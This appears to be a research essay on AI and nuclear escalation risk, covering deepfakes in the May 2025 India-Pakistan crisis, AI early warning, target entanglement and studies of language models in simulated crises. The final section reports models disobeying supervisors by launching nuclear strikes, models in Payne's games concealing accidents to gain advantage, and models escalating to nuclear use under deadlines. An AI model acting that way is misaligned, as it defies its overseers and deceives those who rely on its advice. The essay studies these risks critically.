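Much of the false material did not require AI. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) examined 437 posts on X and found much old footage and many video-game clips. Only 73 of the posts carried a correction from users. Pratik Sinha, a co-founder of Alt News, told Article 14 that there was about as much disinformation as in the two countries' 2019 crisis, before convincing AI fakes were easy to make. AI may have made some of the false material more convincing without greatly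 increasing the amount.

The claims about nuclear weapons are weaker. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) identifies fabricated reports of nuclear radiation leaks but does not say they were made with AI. Nazir and Imtiaz write that AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated during the conflict. This would be the most important fake, but their claim remains unverified.

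There is also no good evidence that a fake changed what either government did. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate writes that online disinformation contributed to the escalation, but its count of posts cannot establish that. Khan and colleagues say they did not try to measure the effect on public opinion. Governments can also check many claims for themselves. For example, Pakistan's leaders knew what their own spokesman had said, and India's air force had its own evidence about which aircraft it had shot down.

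Forgeries would be more dangerous when a government cannot check them quickly. In an article for the Modern War Institute, James Johnson suggests that a third party could spread false reports of a missile launch or a nuclear detonation to make a crisis worse. Satellite data could disprove a false report of a detonation within minutes, but a fake recording of an enemy leader ordering preparations for an attack would be harder to disprove, because satellites cannot observe intent.

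Software that collects reports for commanders could make this problem worse by counting one forgery several times. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, and a news report is five times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. One such report raises the chance to about 5 per cent. If four outlets repeat the same fake and the program treats their reports as independent, its estimate rises to about 86 per cent. Human analysts make this mistake too, but they may notice that all four stories rest on the same video.

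### The case for AI in early warning

AI might nevertheless make warning systems safer. Schelling's trade-off between missing real attacks and raising false alarms applies to a system of a given quality, but a better system can reduce both. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could do this by combining satellite and radar data faster than analysts can, comparing a suspected launch with known missile signatures, and spotting odd readings that indicate a broken sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reject false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude.

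In the worked example, cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 checks would make them ten times rarer and raise the chance that an alarm in the crisis is real from 91 to 99 per cent. That is an improvement if the new error rate holds in wartime. If the false-alarm rate in a crisis is still one in 100 checks, leaders will be 99 per cent sure that each alarm is real when half of them are false.

A detector that catches more attacks also makes the absence of an alarm more reassuring. Suppose *q*, the prior chance of an attack, is 1 in 100. If a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. If AI raises the catch rate to 99.9 per cent, it falls to about 1 in 100,000. A leader who trusts the detector then has less reason to strike first out of fear.

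Ford argues that AI should be judged against what leaders have now, which is a few minutes and a short menu of prepared plans. AI might do worse than a room full of experts with days to think, but a president facing a nuclear warning will not have those experts or that time. Ford is writing mainly about tools for comparing possible responses, but the same test makes sense for warning systems. Under existing human procedures, bomber crews went to their aircraft twice in four days because of one bad chip.

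AI should also be compared with simpler fixes, because its added value would lie in catching errors that they miss. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check NORAD's messages against the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. That rule needs no AI and would have prevented both alerts. However, the Government Accountability Office later found that false reports were still occurring after NORAD had dealt with the known faults.

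A fair trial would run an AI system beside the existing one on the same live data, but without letting the AI raise an alarm. Testers could then give both systems hard cases: a simulated attack shown on the live displays, sunlight reflected off clouds, poisoned data, and the loss of half the satellites. They would need to measure how often each system is wrong, how long its operators take to reject a false alarm, and whether the AI is right nine times in ten when it reports 90 per cent confidence. They would also need to know whether the AI fails on the same cases as the sensors it is supposed to check, because its agreement with them could then make operators more confident without giving them independent evidence.

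About 3,000 peacetime checks without a false alarm would support the claim that the peacetime false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000, but no number of such checks can establish the rate in a war. The case for AI is therefore strongest for narrow jobs with plenty of real examples, such as finding a faulty sensor, and weakest for deciding whether an enemy means to attack, a judgement that CSET would reserve for people.

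## Conventional attacks that threaten nuclear forces

A government can fear a nuclear attack even when its warning system is working perfectly. If conventional missiles destroy an early-warning radar during a war, the government has to guess why. The attacker may only have wanted its other conventional missiles to get through, or it may have wanted to hide nuclear missiles that would follow. AI could make such attacks more frequent by helping armed forces find and hit more targets. It might also help them find nuclear weapons that had been safe because they were hidden.

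### Systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

Entanglement is the sharing of equipment between conventional and nuclear missions. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, lists several forms: missiles and aircraft that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, nuclear and conventional units that share bases and support, and conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear forces or the systems that direct them.

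China's DF-26 missile, which can reach the American bases on Guam, can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* describes what might happen if American forces hunted DF-26s, believing they were conventionally armed. If some were nuclear, a successful hunt would destroy part of China's nuclear force without anyone in Washington having chosen to. Image-recognition software may pick a launcher out of traffic, but a photograph does not show which warhead the missile carries.

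SIPRI points out that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks and can trigger missile defences. An enemy firing conventional missiles at American bases would therefore have a good reason to blind the satellites, and the United States would lose part of its nuclear warning. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls these "incidental attacks", because the attacker intends to disable the conventional function and damages the nuclear one in the process.

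James Acton, a nuclear-policy specialist at Carnegie, gives four reasons why the danger is growing. Conventional weapons have become better at hitting satellites, radars and command posts. Nuclear command relies increasingly on systems that also serve conventional forces, certainly in the United States and probably in Russia and China. The United States cut back on spare systems after the Cold War to save money. And all three powers are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the enemy's command systems.

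New weapons can also give nuclear early-warning systems a new role in conventional war. Boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then glide to their targets, are largely invisible to the big early-warning radars, so satellites are the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deploys conventional boost-glide weapons, Russia's early-warning satellites will become useful in a conventional war, which will give American commanders a reason to attack them.

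### How a conventional campaign can look like a first strike

The political scientist Barry Posen developed the basic argument during the Cold War. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen 1982) examines NATO's northern flank, close to the home ports of many Soviet missile submarines. NATO forces sent there to sink Soviet attack submarines would have endangered the missile submarines too. In his later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen treats this kind of escalation as a natural result of conventional fighting, one that requires neither an accident nor a leader who wants nuclear war.

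Posen names three causes. One is the security dilemma, in which a force that one side built to protect its ships may look to the other side like one built to destroy its nuclear deterrent. Another is the "fog of war", the confusion of battle that leaves leaders unsure what the enemy has hit or why. The third is offensive doctrine, which calls for attacks deep in enemy territory early in a war, including on radars and headquarters that the enemy also needs for its nuclear forces.

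*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) focuses on attacks against shared command and warning systems and identifies three pressures to escalate. Each changes a different quantity in the simple model of a leader's choice.

| Acton's term | What the leader fears | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis instability | Losing nuclear forces, or control of them, before using them | Raises *S*, the harm if the opponent starts a nuclear war |
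| Misinterpreted warning | That the attack is the prelude to a nuclear strike | Raises *p*, the probability of such a strike |
| Damage-limitation window | Losing the ability to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they fly | *F*, the harm from striking first, looks lower now than it will later |

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge applied the argument to a war over Taiwan in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). She concludes that American conventional attacks could give China reasonable grounds to fear for its nuclear forces, and that limited nuclear use might then look to China like its least bad option. A 2018 essay based on this work, *Beijing’s Nuclear Option*, which Al Majalla reprinted, gives the details.

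At sea, China's attack submarines and its nuclear-armed missile submarines shared transmitters on shore. Destroying the transmitters to hamper the attack submarines would have cut Beijing off from part of its nuclear deterrent. An American crew might also have sunk a missile submarine by mistake, since submarines are hard to identify in the crowded, noisy Taiwan Strait. China had only four missile submarines at the time, so two mistakes would have halved that fleet.

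On land, China's conventional and nuclear missile units often came under the same base headquarters, so they probably shared supply networks and patrol routes. Before attacking the conventional missiles, American aircraft would have to weaken China's air defences, which would also leave the nuclear missiles less protected. American forces also usually try to blind an opponent early in a war, so Chinese leaders might not know how much of their nuclear deterrent was left.

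Talmadge's historical evidence comes from 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on a disputed border and a larger conflict followed. Moscow made veiled nuclear threats that it never meant to carry out. Chinese leaders dismissed them at first, but later became convinced three times that a nuclear attack was imminent. They suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons, and they put their small nuclear force on alert. China had begun the conflict believing that nuclear weapons would not matter, so the case shows how quickly a government's estimate of *p* can rise during a war. But China did not use a nuclear weapon, and it eventually agreed to negotiate.

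### A targeting list that leaves out nuclear roles

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) extends Posen's three causes to AI. AI-guided conventional weapons make it harder to tell defence from preparation for a disarming strike. AI worsens the fog of war by adding to the information, some of it forged, that leaders have no time to check. It also gives planners new offensive options, such as tracking mobile launchers or disabling nuclear command networks with cyberattacks. Johnson's argument is conceptual, so it identifies possible effects of AI but does not measure their size. He also sees possible benefits, such as better warning systems that could help Beijing distinguish a conventional attack from a nuclear one.

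Even without malfunctioning, a targeting system could lead a commander to disrupt an enemy's nuclear forces unknowingly. Suppose that in a war over Taiwan, American software ranks Chinese sites by how much their destruction would reduce missile attacks on American ships. A missile headquarters ranks first because it directs many conventional launchers. The database does not record that it also relays orders to a nuclear brigade, perhaps because China has concealed this, or because the analysts who know it work on a more highly classified network. The commander approves a strike, which cuts off Beijing's contact with the brigade.

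An obvious remedy is to record the chance that each site serves nuclear forces and lower the site's score as that chance rises. In this invented example, the software subtracts one point for each percentage point of that chance.

| Site | Conventional value | Chance of a nuclear role | Value after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile headquarters | 90 | 0.50 | 40 |
| Coastal radar | 70 | 0.10 | 60 |
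| Ammunition depot | 60 | 0.02 | 58 |

The headquarters drops from first to last in the ranking. But people must estimate the probabilities and set the size of the penalty, and both depend on secret information about China's forces and guesses about its leaders. The American military already keeps lists of sites that commanders may not attack, or may attack only with special approval, and there is no public evidence that Maven ignores them.

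Even good lists will miss some sites with a nuclear role, and AI increases the number of strikes that could hit one. In the war with Iran, American forces hit about 340 targets a day. If one target in 1,000 had an unrecognised nuclear role, a campaign at that pace would have a 29 per cent chance of hitting at least one such target on the first day and 91 per cent within a week.

Beijing's reaction depends on how strongly it takes the loss as a sign of a coming nuclear strike. Suppose it puts the chance of an American nuclear strike at 5 per cent, and thinks the Americans would be twice as likely to destroy this headquarters if they were preparing such a strike as if they were fighting a conventional war. The loss then raises its estimate to about 10 per cent. If a radar and a submarine transmitter are also destroyed that night, and Beijing counts each as separate evidence of the same strength,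 its estimate reaches 30 per cent. That is above the pre-emption threshold of 20 per cent in the earlier example of a leader facing a terrible defeat. But all three targets could have come from a single conventional target list, and in that case the three losses together should count as little more evidence than one.

Beijing might respond by moving its nuclear launchers out of their garrisons to protect them. American software would detect the movement, and American leaders would have to decide whether China was hiding its missiles or preparing to fire them.

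### The search for mobile missiles and submarines

States put nuclear missiles on trucks and submarines to make them harder for an enemy to find and destroy. These forces provide much of a large power's second-strike capability. AI-assisted surveillance could make them easier to find by searching far more images and sound recordings than analysts can.

AI can help an attacker find a mobile missile sooner, but the attacker still has to track it until a weapon arrives. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour. If analysts take two hours to notice it and a conventional missile takes another half an hour to arrive, the truck could by then be anywhere within 100 kilometres, an area of about 31,000 square kilometres. If AI spots the truck in one minute, the area shrinks to about 1,300 square kilometres. That is still too large, because the missile has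 to land close to the truck. The attacker needs something that keeps watching until the missile arrives, such as a drone, and the defender will try to shoot the drone down, jam it or distract it with decoys.

Talmadge thinks Chinese leaders would take little reassurance from the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces failed to find and destroy Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Some analysts take that failure as proof that mobile missiles are safe, but China's intercontinental missiles are bigger and less mobile than Scuds, and American intelligence has probably tracked them more closely in peacetime.

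Submarines are harder to find because light and radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. AI can help separate the faint sound of a submarine from the sounds of ships and whales, and combine data from many sensors, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached a sensor. A crew that could reliably tell missile submarines from attack submarines would be less likely to sink a missile submarine by mistake, but also better able to hunt one deliberately.

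Finding most of the weapons is not enough to make a first strike safe. Suppose a state has 200 mobile launchers and the attacker destroys 90 per cent of those it finds. If AI raises the share it finds from 50 to 90 per cent, the number of surviving launchers falls from 110 to 38. Those 38 could still destroy dozens of cities. A state with 20 launchers would be left with about 4 instead of 11, and the attacker might hope to stop those with missile defences. SIPRI similarly judges that large and varied arsenals will probably stay survivable in the near term, but that smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

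In the model, effective tracking reduces *F*, the harm from a nuclear war the leader starts. For a leader with *D* = 30 and *S* = 100, cutting *F* from 60 to 40 lowers the pre-emption threshold from 0.43 to 0.14. If a false alarm raised *p* to 0.35, this leader would wait if *F* were 60 but strike if it were 40.

This can happen even if the tracking does not work. Acton believes that the United States could not deprive China or Russia of its ability to retaliate now or in the foreseeable future. But the United States openly plans for attacks on their nuclear forces, and political leaders may not understand how badly those attacks would probably go. If the true value of *F* is 95, the threshold should be 0.93, but a leader who has seen an impressive demonstration and believes that *F* is 40 will act on a threshold of 0.14.

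If Beijing thinks American leaders trust their tracking, it will expect them to strike on weaker evidence, and its own estimate of *p* will rise. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. Such mistakes are hard to correct because neither government will reveal which launchers it can find.

States can protect themselves by building more nuclear weapons, and SIPRI thinks China's worry about advanced American conventional forces is probably one reason for its nuclear build-up. A bigger arsenal makes a disarming strike less plausible, which raises *F* for the attacker and should calm both sides. Planning to launch on warning of an attack is a riskier form of protection. Acton wrote in 2019 that China appeared to be considering this. If China adopts such a plan, a conventional attack on its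 warning radars would threaten the one system its leaders could use to judge whether they can still wait.

### Four days in May 2025

The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best recent case of two nuclear-armed states attacking each other's territory with conventional missiles. The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India suspended a treaty on sharing river water, and Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft.

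On 7 May, shortly after 1 a.m., India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist camps. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary explains that India avoided striking Pakistan's armed forces to signal restraint. But two of the targets lay deep in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, and India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time. Pakistan said it had shot down six Indian jets, though Clary finds evidence for up to four.

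That night Pakistan appears to have sent drones and missiles against Indian military sites. India named 15 locations it said were targeted, while Pakistan denied the attack had happened. On the morning of 8 May India sent drones against Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. India said its response matched Pakistan's attack in kind and intensity. The Indian attack looked new and unprovoked to Pakistanis who believed their government's denial.

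The drone attacks continued into 9 May. That day, American officials received alarming intelligence, and Vice President JD Vance telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a dramatic escalation. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) cites press reports that the intelligence suggested India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile, and that the Trump administration feared the conflict might turn nuclear.

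The heaviest exchange came early on 10 May. India attacked at least 11 sites, including airbases, radars and command centres. Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India, which it had not done in earlier conflicts. The order of events is unclear, because India seems to have intercepted a Pakistani missile before its own main strikes began.

One of India's targets was Nur Khan airbase, near Pakistan's capital. The Strategic Plans Division, which is responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning, is in the same military area, with offices more than a kilometre from the base. Clary judges that India "remained several doors away" from a nuclear target, but he also told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the strike as more dangerous than India intended. Pakistan's foreign minister said the attack had left the country with no option but to retaliate. There is very little evidence for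 a rumour that India also hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and India's air force denied it.

Later that morning, reports said that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal. The defence minister denied this a few hours later. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, had been phoning both governments. At 8:45 a.m. Pakistani time, Pakistan's director of military operations tried to reach his Indian counterpart on their hotline, but the Indian general was in a meeting. They spoke four hours later and, in a second call at 3 p.m., agreed on a ceasefire that took effect at 4:30, about 88 hours after the first strikes.

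Mhairi McClafferty, who interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials for the British think tank BASIC, concludes that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Both sides thought they could control it and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, which encouraged them to take greater conventional risks. She credits American diplomacy, the hotline, and each government's ability to claim success at home with ending the crisis. Those claims may make the next crisis worse, because India believes it proved that it can strike Pakistan without causing nuclear escalation, while Pakistan believes it proved that it can deter such strikes.

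Much less is known about AI's role. There is no public evidence that software chose Nur Khan as a target, or that an AI error made either government think a nuclear attack was coming. The conflict shows that two nuclear powers can go from strikes on militant camps to strikes near a nuclear headquarters in three days for ordinary political and military reasons. It also shows the value of a slow pace, since forces on a ten-minute cycle could have made 24 moves in the four hours between the missed call and the first conversation.

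### Do leaders avoid nuclear targets?

Critics of these arguments reply that governments know about the danger and will avoid it. Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, answered Talmadge in a letter reproduced in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018). He wrote that the nuclear threshold in a conflict between the United States and China is very high, and criticised her for assuming that Washington would immediately begin a full-scale assault.

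There is some evidence that the Pentagon is aware of this risk. Its 2019 report on Chinese military power acknowledged that attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could harm China's nuclear command and create pressure to use nuclear weapons or lose them. *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, in Defense News, observes that the report offered war planners no guidance on the problem, since that was beyond its purpose. Planners may have received such guidance in secret.

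India's conduct is better evidence because it comes from real fighting. India avoided all Pakistani military targets on the first night and stayed away from known nuclear sites throughout. However, leaving the air defences alone may have contributed to its aircraft losses, and by the next morning India was attacking radars. It gave up part of its restraint within about a day, once that restraint seemed to be hurting it militarily.

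Sparing forces that might have a nuclear role would require a much greater sacrifice in a war over Taiwan. If missiles from the Chinese mainland were sinking American ships, a president who spared the missile forces' headquarters because it might also serve nuclear forces would be accepting more American deaths. American players in the CSIS wargames did not reliably avoid attacking China's nuclear forces, but no China team used nuclear weapons in response. The games are therefore evidence against the claim that commanders will avoid nuclear forces, but they support Blair's view that a government can lose some of those forces without resorting to nuclear weapons.

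SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. In 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to include drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use, but it has not used a nuclear weapon. Russia had little reason to think these attacks were preparation for a nuclear strike, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. If American drones had hit the same radar, Moscow's estimate of *p* could have risen much further.

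Software could help commanders avoid striking nuclear forces by warning them that a target may have a nuclear role or by proposing another target. But if China learned that American forces spared any site with a suspected nuclear role, it would have a reason to put more conventional missiles at those sites. Talmadge suspects that Beijing already sees an advantage in mixing its nuclear and conventional forces, because the risk of nuclear war may discourage the United States from fighting at all.

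## What language models recommend in simulated crises

A language model's advice about nuclear weapons depends heavily on how someone asks for it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about crises to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than one in 10,000 answers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had the same model play one of two rival states until one side won, and it crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) offered GPT-5.2 certain victory over a country that could not retaliate, and the model launched in at least 93 per cent of runs.

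Language models already help American analysts develop courses of action in Maven, so what the models recommend matters even if no government lets them make decisions. Their recommendations can make a nuclear gamble look safer or more promising than it is, and can omit a possible settlement.

### The first studies, in 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for invented countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models in that study escalated, sometimes suddenly and with little warning. Peaceful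 actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear use was rare.

Rivera and colleagues point out in a policy brief on the study that the most escalatory and least predictable of the five models was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. The result suggests that such training makes models more restrained, but one model without it is weak evidence.

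Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none nuclear. The models' and experts' choices were similar for about half of the actions but differed systematically for the rest, and the models could be more aggressive. How aggressive they were depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a team's decisions directly or first had the model write out the team's discussion. In those discussions the simulated players hardly responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds and preferences did not make them behave like different people.

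In a Taiwan Strait wargame described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), however, the AI was more cautious than the people. Both played the American National Security Council in separate runs. The people kept escalating and signalling that they would confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This is weak evidence because it comes from one exercise, but it is a reason to doubt that language models are always more hawkish than people.

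Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 test in which Xu and colleagues put 12 newer models through simulated crises. Some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem.

### Twenty-one nuclear games

Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, tested how models behave over a long crisis, where they can build a reputation and exploit it. He used GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played two fictional states that resemble the Cold War superpowers around 1960, one with many more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

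In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice first.

The models chose from 30 actions adapted from Kahn's ladder, running from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that ranked them. The side that had gone higher on the ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

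| Share of games in which the model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model's percentages are out of 14 cases, because a game in which a model plays itself counts twice. The 86 and 64 per cent for limited nuclear use therefore represent 12 and 9 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

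The row for limited nuclear use also probably overstates how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Two of the rungs above it are only threats, so a model that jumped straight to threatening the enemy's cities would still count toward that row. Under the game's rules, a strategic threat had its full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, and Payne records three occasions on which a side made such a threat without that full effect. Claude often stopped at the rung for strategic threats, and in one game described it as "staying below actual nuclear use".

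Payne first gives the widely reported figure of 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and later as the share with tactical nuclear use. Both can be right, since each would mean 20 of the 21 games, but the second figure relies on the same threshold and may include games with threats alone. Neither figure means that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of their decisions.

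Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The most accommodating action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that the models' training may make it hard for them to concede, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

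The game's rules are a simpler possible explanation. A side that made a concession would fall below its rival on the ladder and lose territory. One of the eight unused options was to propose a ceasefire, but the rival had no way to accept, because a game could end only in a territorial victory, a surrender, mutual destruction or at the turn limit. In some scenarios, players were also warned that they would lose their allies if they backed down. A human player might have avoided concessions too. The finding still matters to anyone who gives a planning system a similar goal, because a system that scores every concession as a loss is unlikely to recommend a settlement.

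Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the level of nuclear signalling or higher, and after four of the 28 actions at the level of limited use or higher.

The models also had to predict each other's actions, a task close to the assessments of intent that language models make in Maven. Between 51 and 66 per cent of their forecasts were close to what the opponent did. Between 6 and 11 per cent underestimated the opponent's escalation by at least 200 points, on a ladder where limited nuclear use is at 450 and full nuclear war at 1,000. One such miss came on the last turn of a game, when Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons and mobilise its conventional forces, because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened more than it did. GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes.

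The course of a game depended a lot on which models played each other. When Claude played itself, the game went nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in a crisis over alliances, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. It crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games with no deadline and in every game with one. With a deadline, the median of its highest action per game rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between a threat against cities and a final warning.

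In one of the deadline games, a contest over rare minerals, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win the whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and chose a limited nuclear strike, which won it the game. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

The simple model shows why a deadline might have this effect on any player, human or AI. Suppose defeat is a loss of 50, catastrophe is a loss of 100, and nuclear use has a 0.4 chance of averting defeat. If a side is behind but has an even chance of recovering, its expected loss from fighting on, *D*, is 25, and it should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 0.13. On the last turn it can no longer recover, so *D* is 50 and the tolerable risk rises to 0.40. Payne's models were in roughly this situation, since a side that was behind improved its position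 on about half of its turns.

The games with and without deadlines are hard to compare because they also used different scenarios, and some of the scenarios with deadlines pushed the players hard towards nuclear use. In the first-strike scenario, the briefing warned that the opponent might launch within hours, that the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In the simple model's terms, this set *p* close to 1 before the game began. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

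Two results suggest that the deadline itself made GPT-5.2 more likely to escalate. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in both of its games over minerals, although nobody's survival was at stake. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 chose to de-escalate in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the briefing was just as alarming but no deadline was enforced.

Commanders in real wars also face deadlines, even though no referee measures territory on a final turn. An invasion force may have supplies for only a few more days, as in the CSIS wargames, or an ultimatum may be about to expire. A staff officer who tells a model that the operation will fail unless something changes by Friday has given it a deadline, perhaps without realising that this could change its advice. Testing a model only on open-ended crises could therefore miss its most dangerous recommendations.

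### Accidents in the simulation

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because of Payne's accident rule. Whenever a side took an action at the level of nuclear signalling or higher, there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance that the simulation would move the action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder, depending on how high the model had judged the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

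In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and the rule moved that choice up one rung to full nuclear war. In the other, it chose several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule moved that choice up three rungs. Payne makes clear in the main text that GPT-5.2 did not choose full nuclear war, though some of the footnotes say it did. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game, after GPT-5.2 had signalled a final nuclear warning three turns in a row.

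Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, largely because of the accident rates Payne chose. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, ten such actions carry a 65 per cent chance of at least one. Nobody knows the real rate for nuclear forces in a war, so the games don't provide a reliable estimate of how often accidents would happen.

Payne's simulations are useful evidence of how models respond to accidents. His instructions prompted models that had an accident to consider telling their opponents, but none did. Several wrote privately that the accident might help them by making them look more willing to take risks. Their opponents usually treated the accident as deliberate and as evidence of an aggressive character. Real governments have reasons to be more open, since they want to survive as well as win. In May 2025, India and Pakistan used a hotline to end their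 fighting. But an AI adviser that keeps quiet about an accident to gain an advantage could turn accidental escalation into deliberate war.

### A benchmark of 380,000 answers

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test with much simpler questions. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which state the model was advising and adding sentences to some versions. They gave each prompt to eight models five times each, producing about 380,000 responses.

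In each escalation scenario, the model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, an extreme case of the attacks on nuclear forces described in the previous section. One version of this scenario adds that some people are advocating a high-yield nuclear strike. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected a nuclear first strike as disproportionate and recommended a nuclear threat.

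| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts on which all five runs agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.75% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.65% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.93% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 0.98% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
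| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.74% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.89% | 37% | 27% |

The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons. Each did so less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a program that answered at random. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, and threats and use together made up 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that models that recommend nuclear threats this often could make such threats seem normal.

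The answers were also unstable. Across all eight models, the five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options changed between runs. On 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in ten and five officers separately ask it the same question, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation. An officer who already favours a nuclear threat can also keep asking until the model recommends one.

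Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often, so a model can be consistent without being cautious. Military staff who tested it by asking the same question several times might trust it more because its answer stayed the same, even if that answer was to use nuclear weapons.

The models' recommendations depended heavily on which state they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use on average 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 17 per cent for Russia, 12 per cent for China and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because nuclear doctrines differ and some of the variation may be sensible. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

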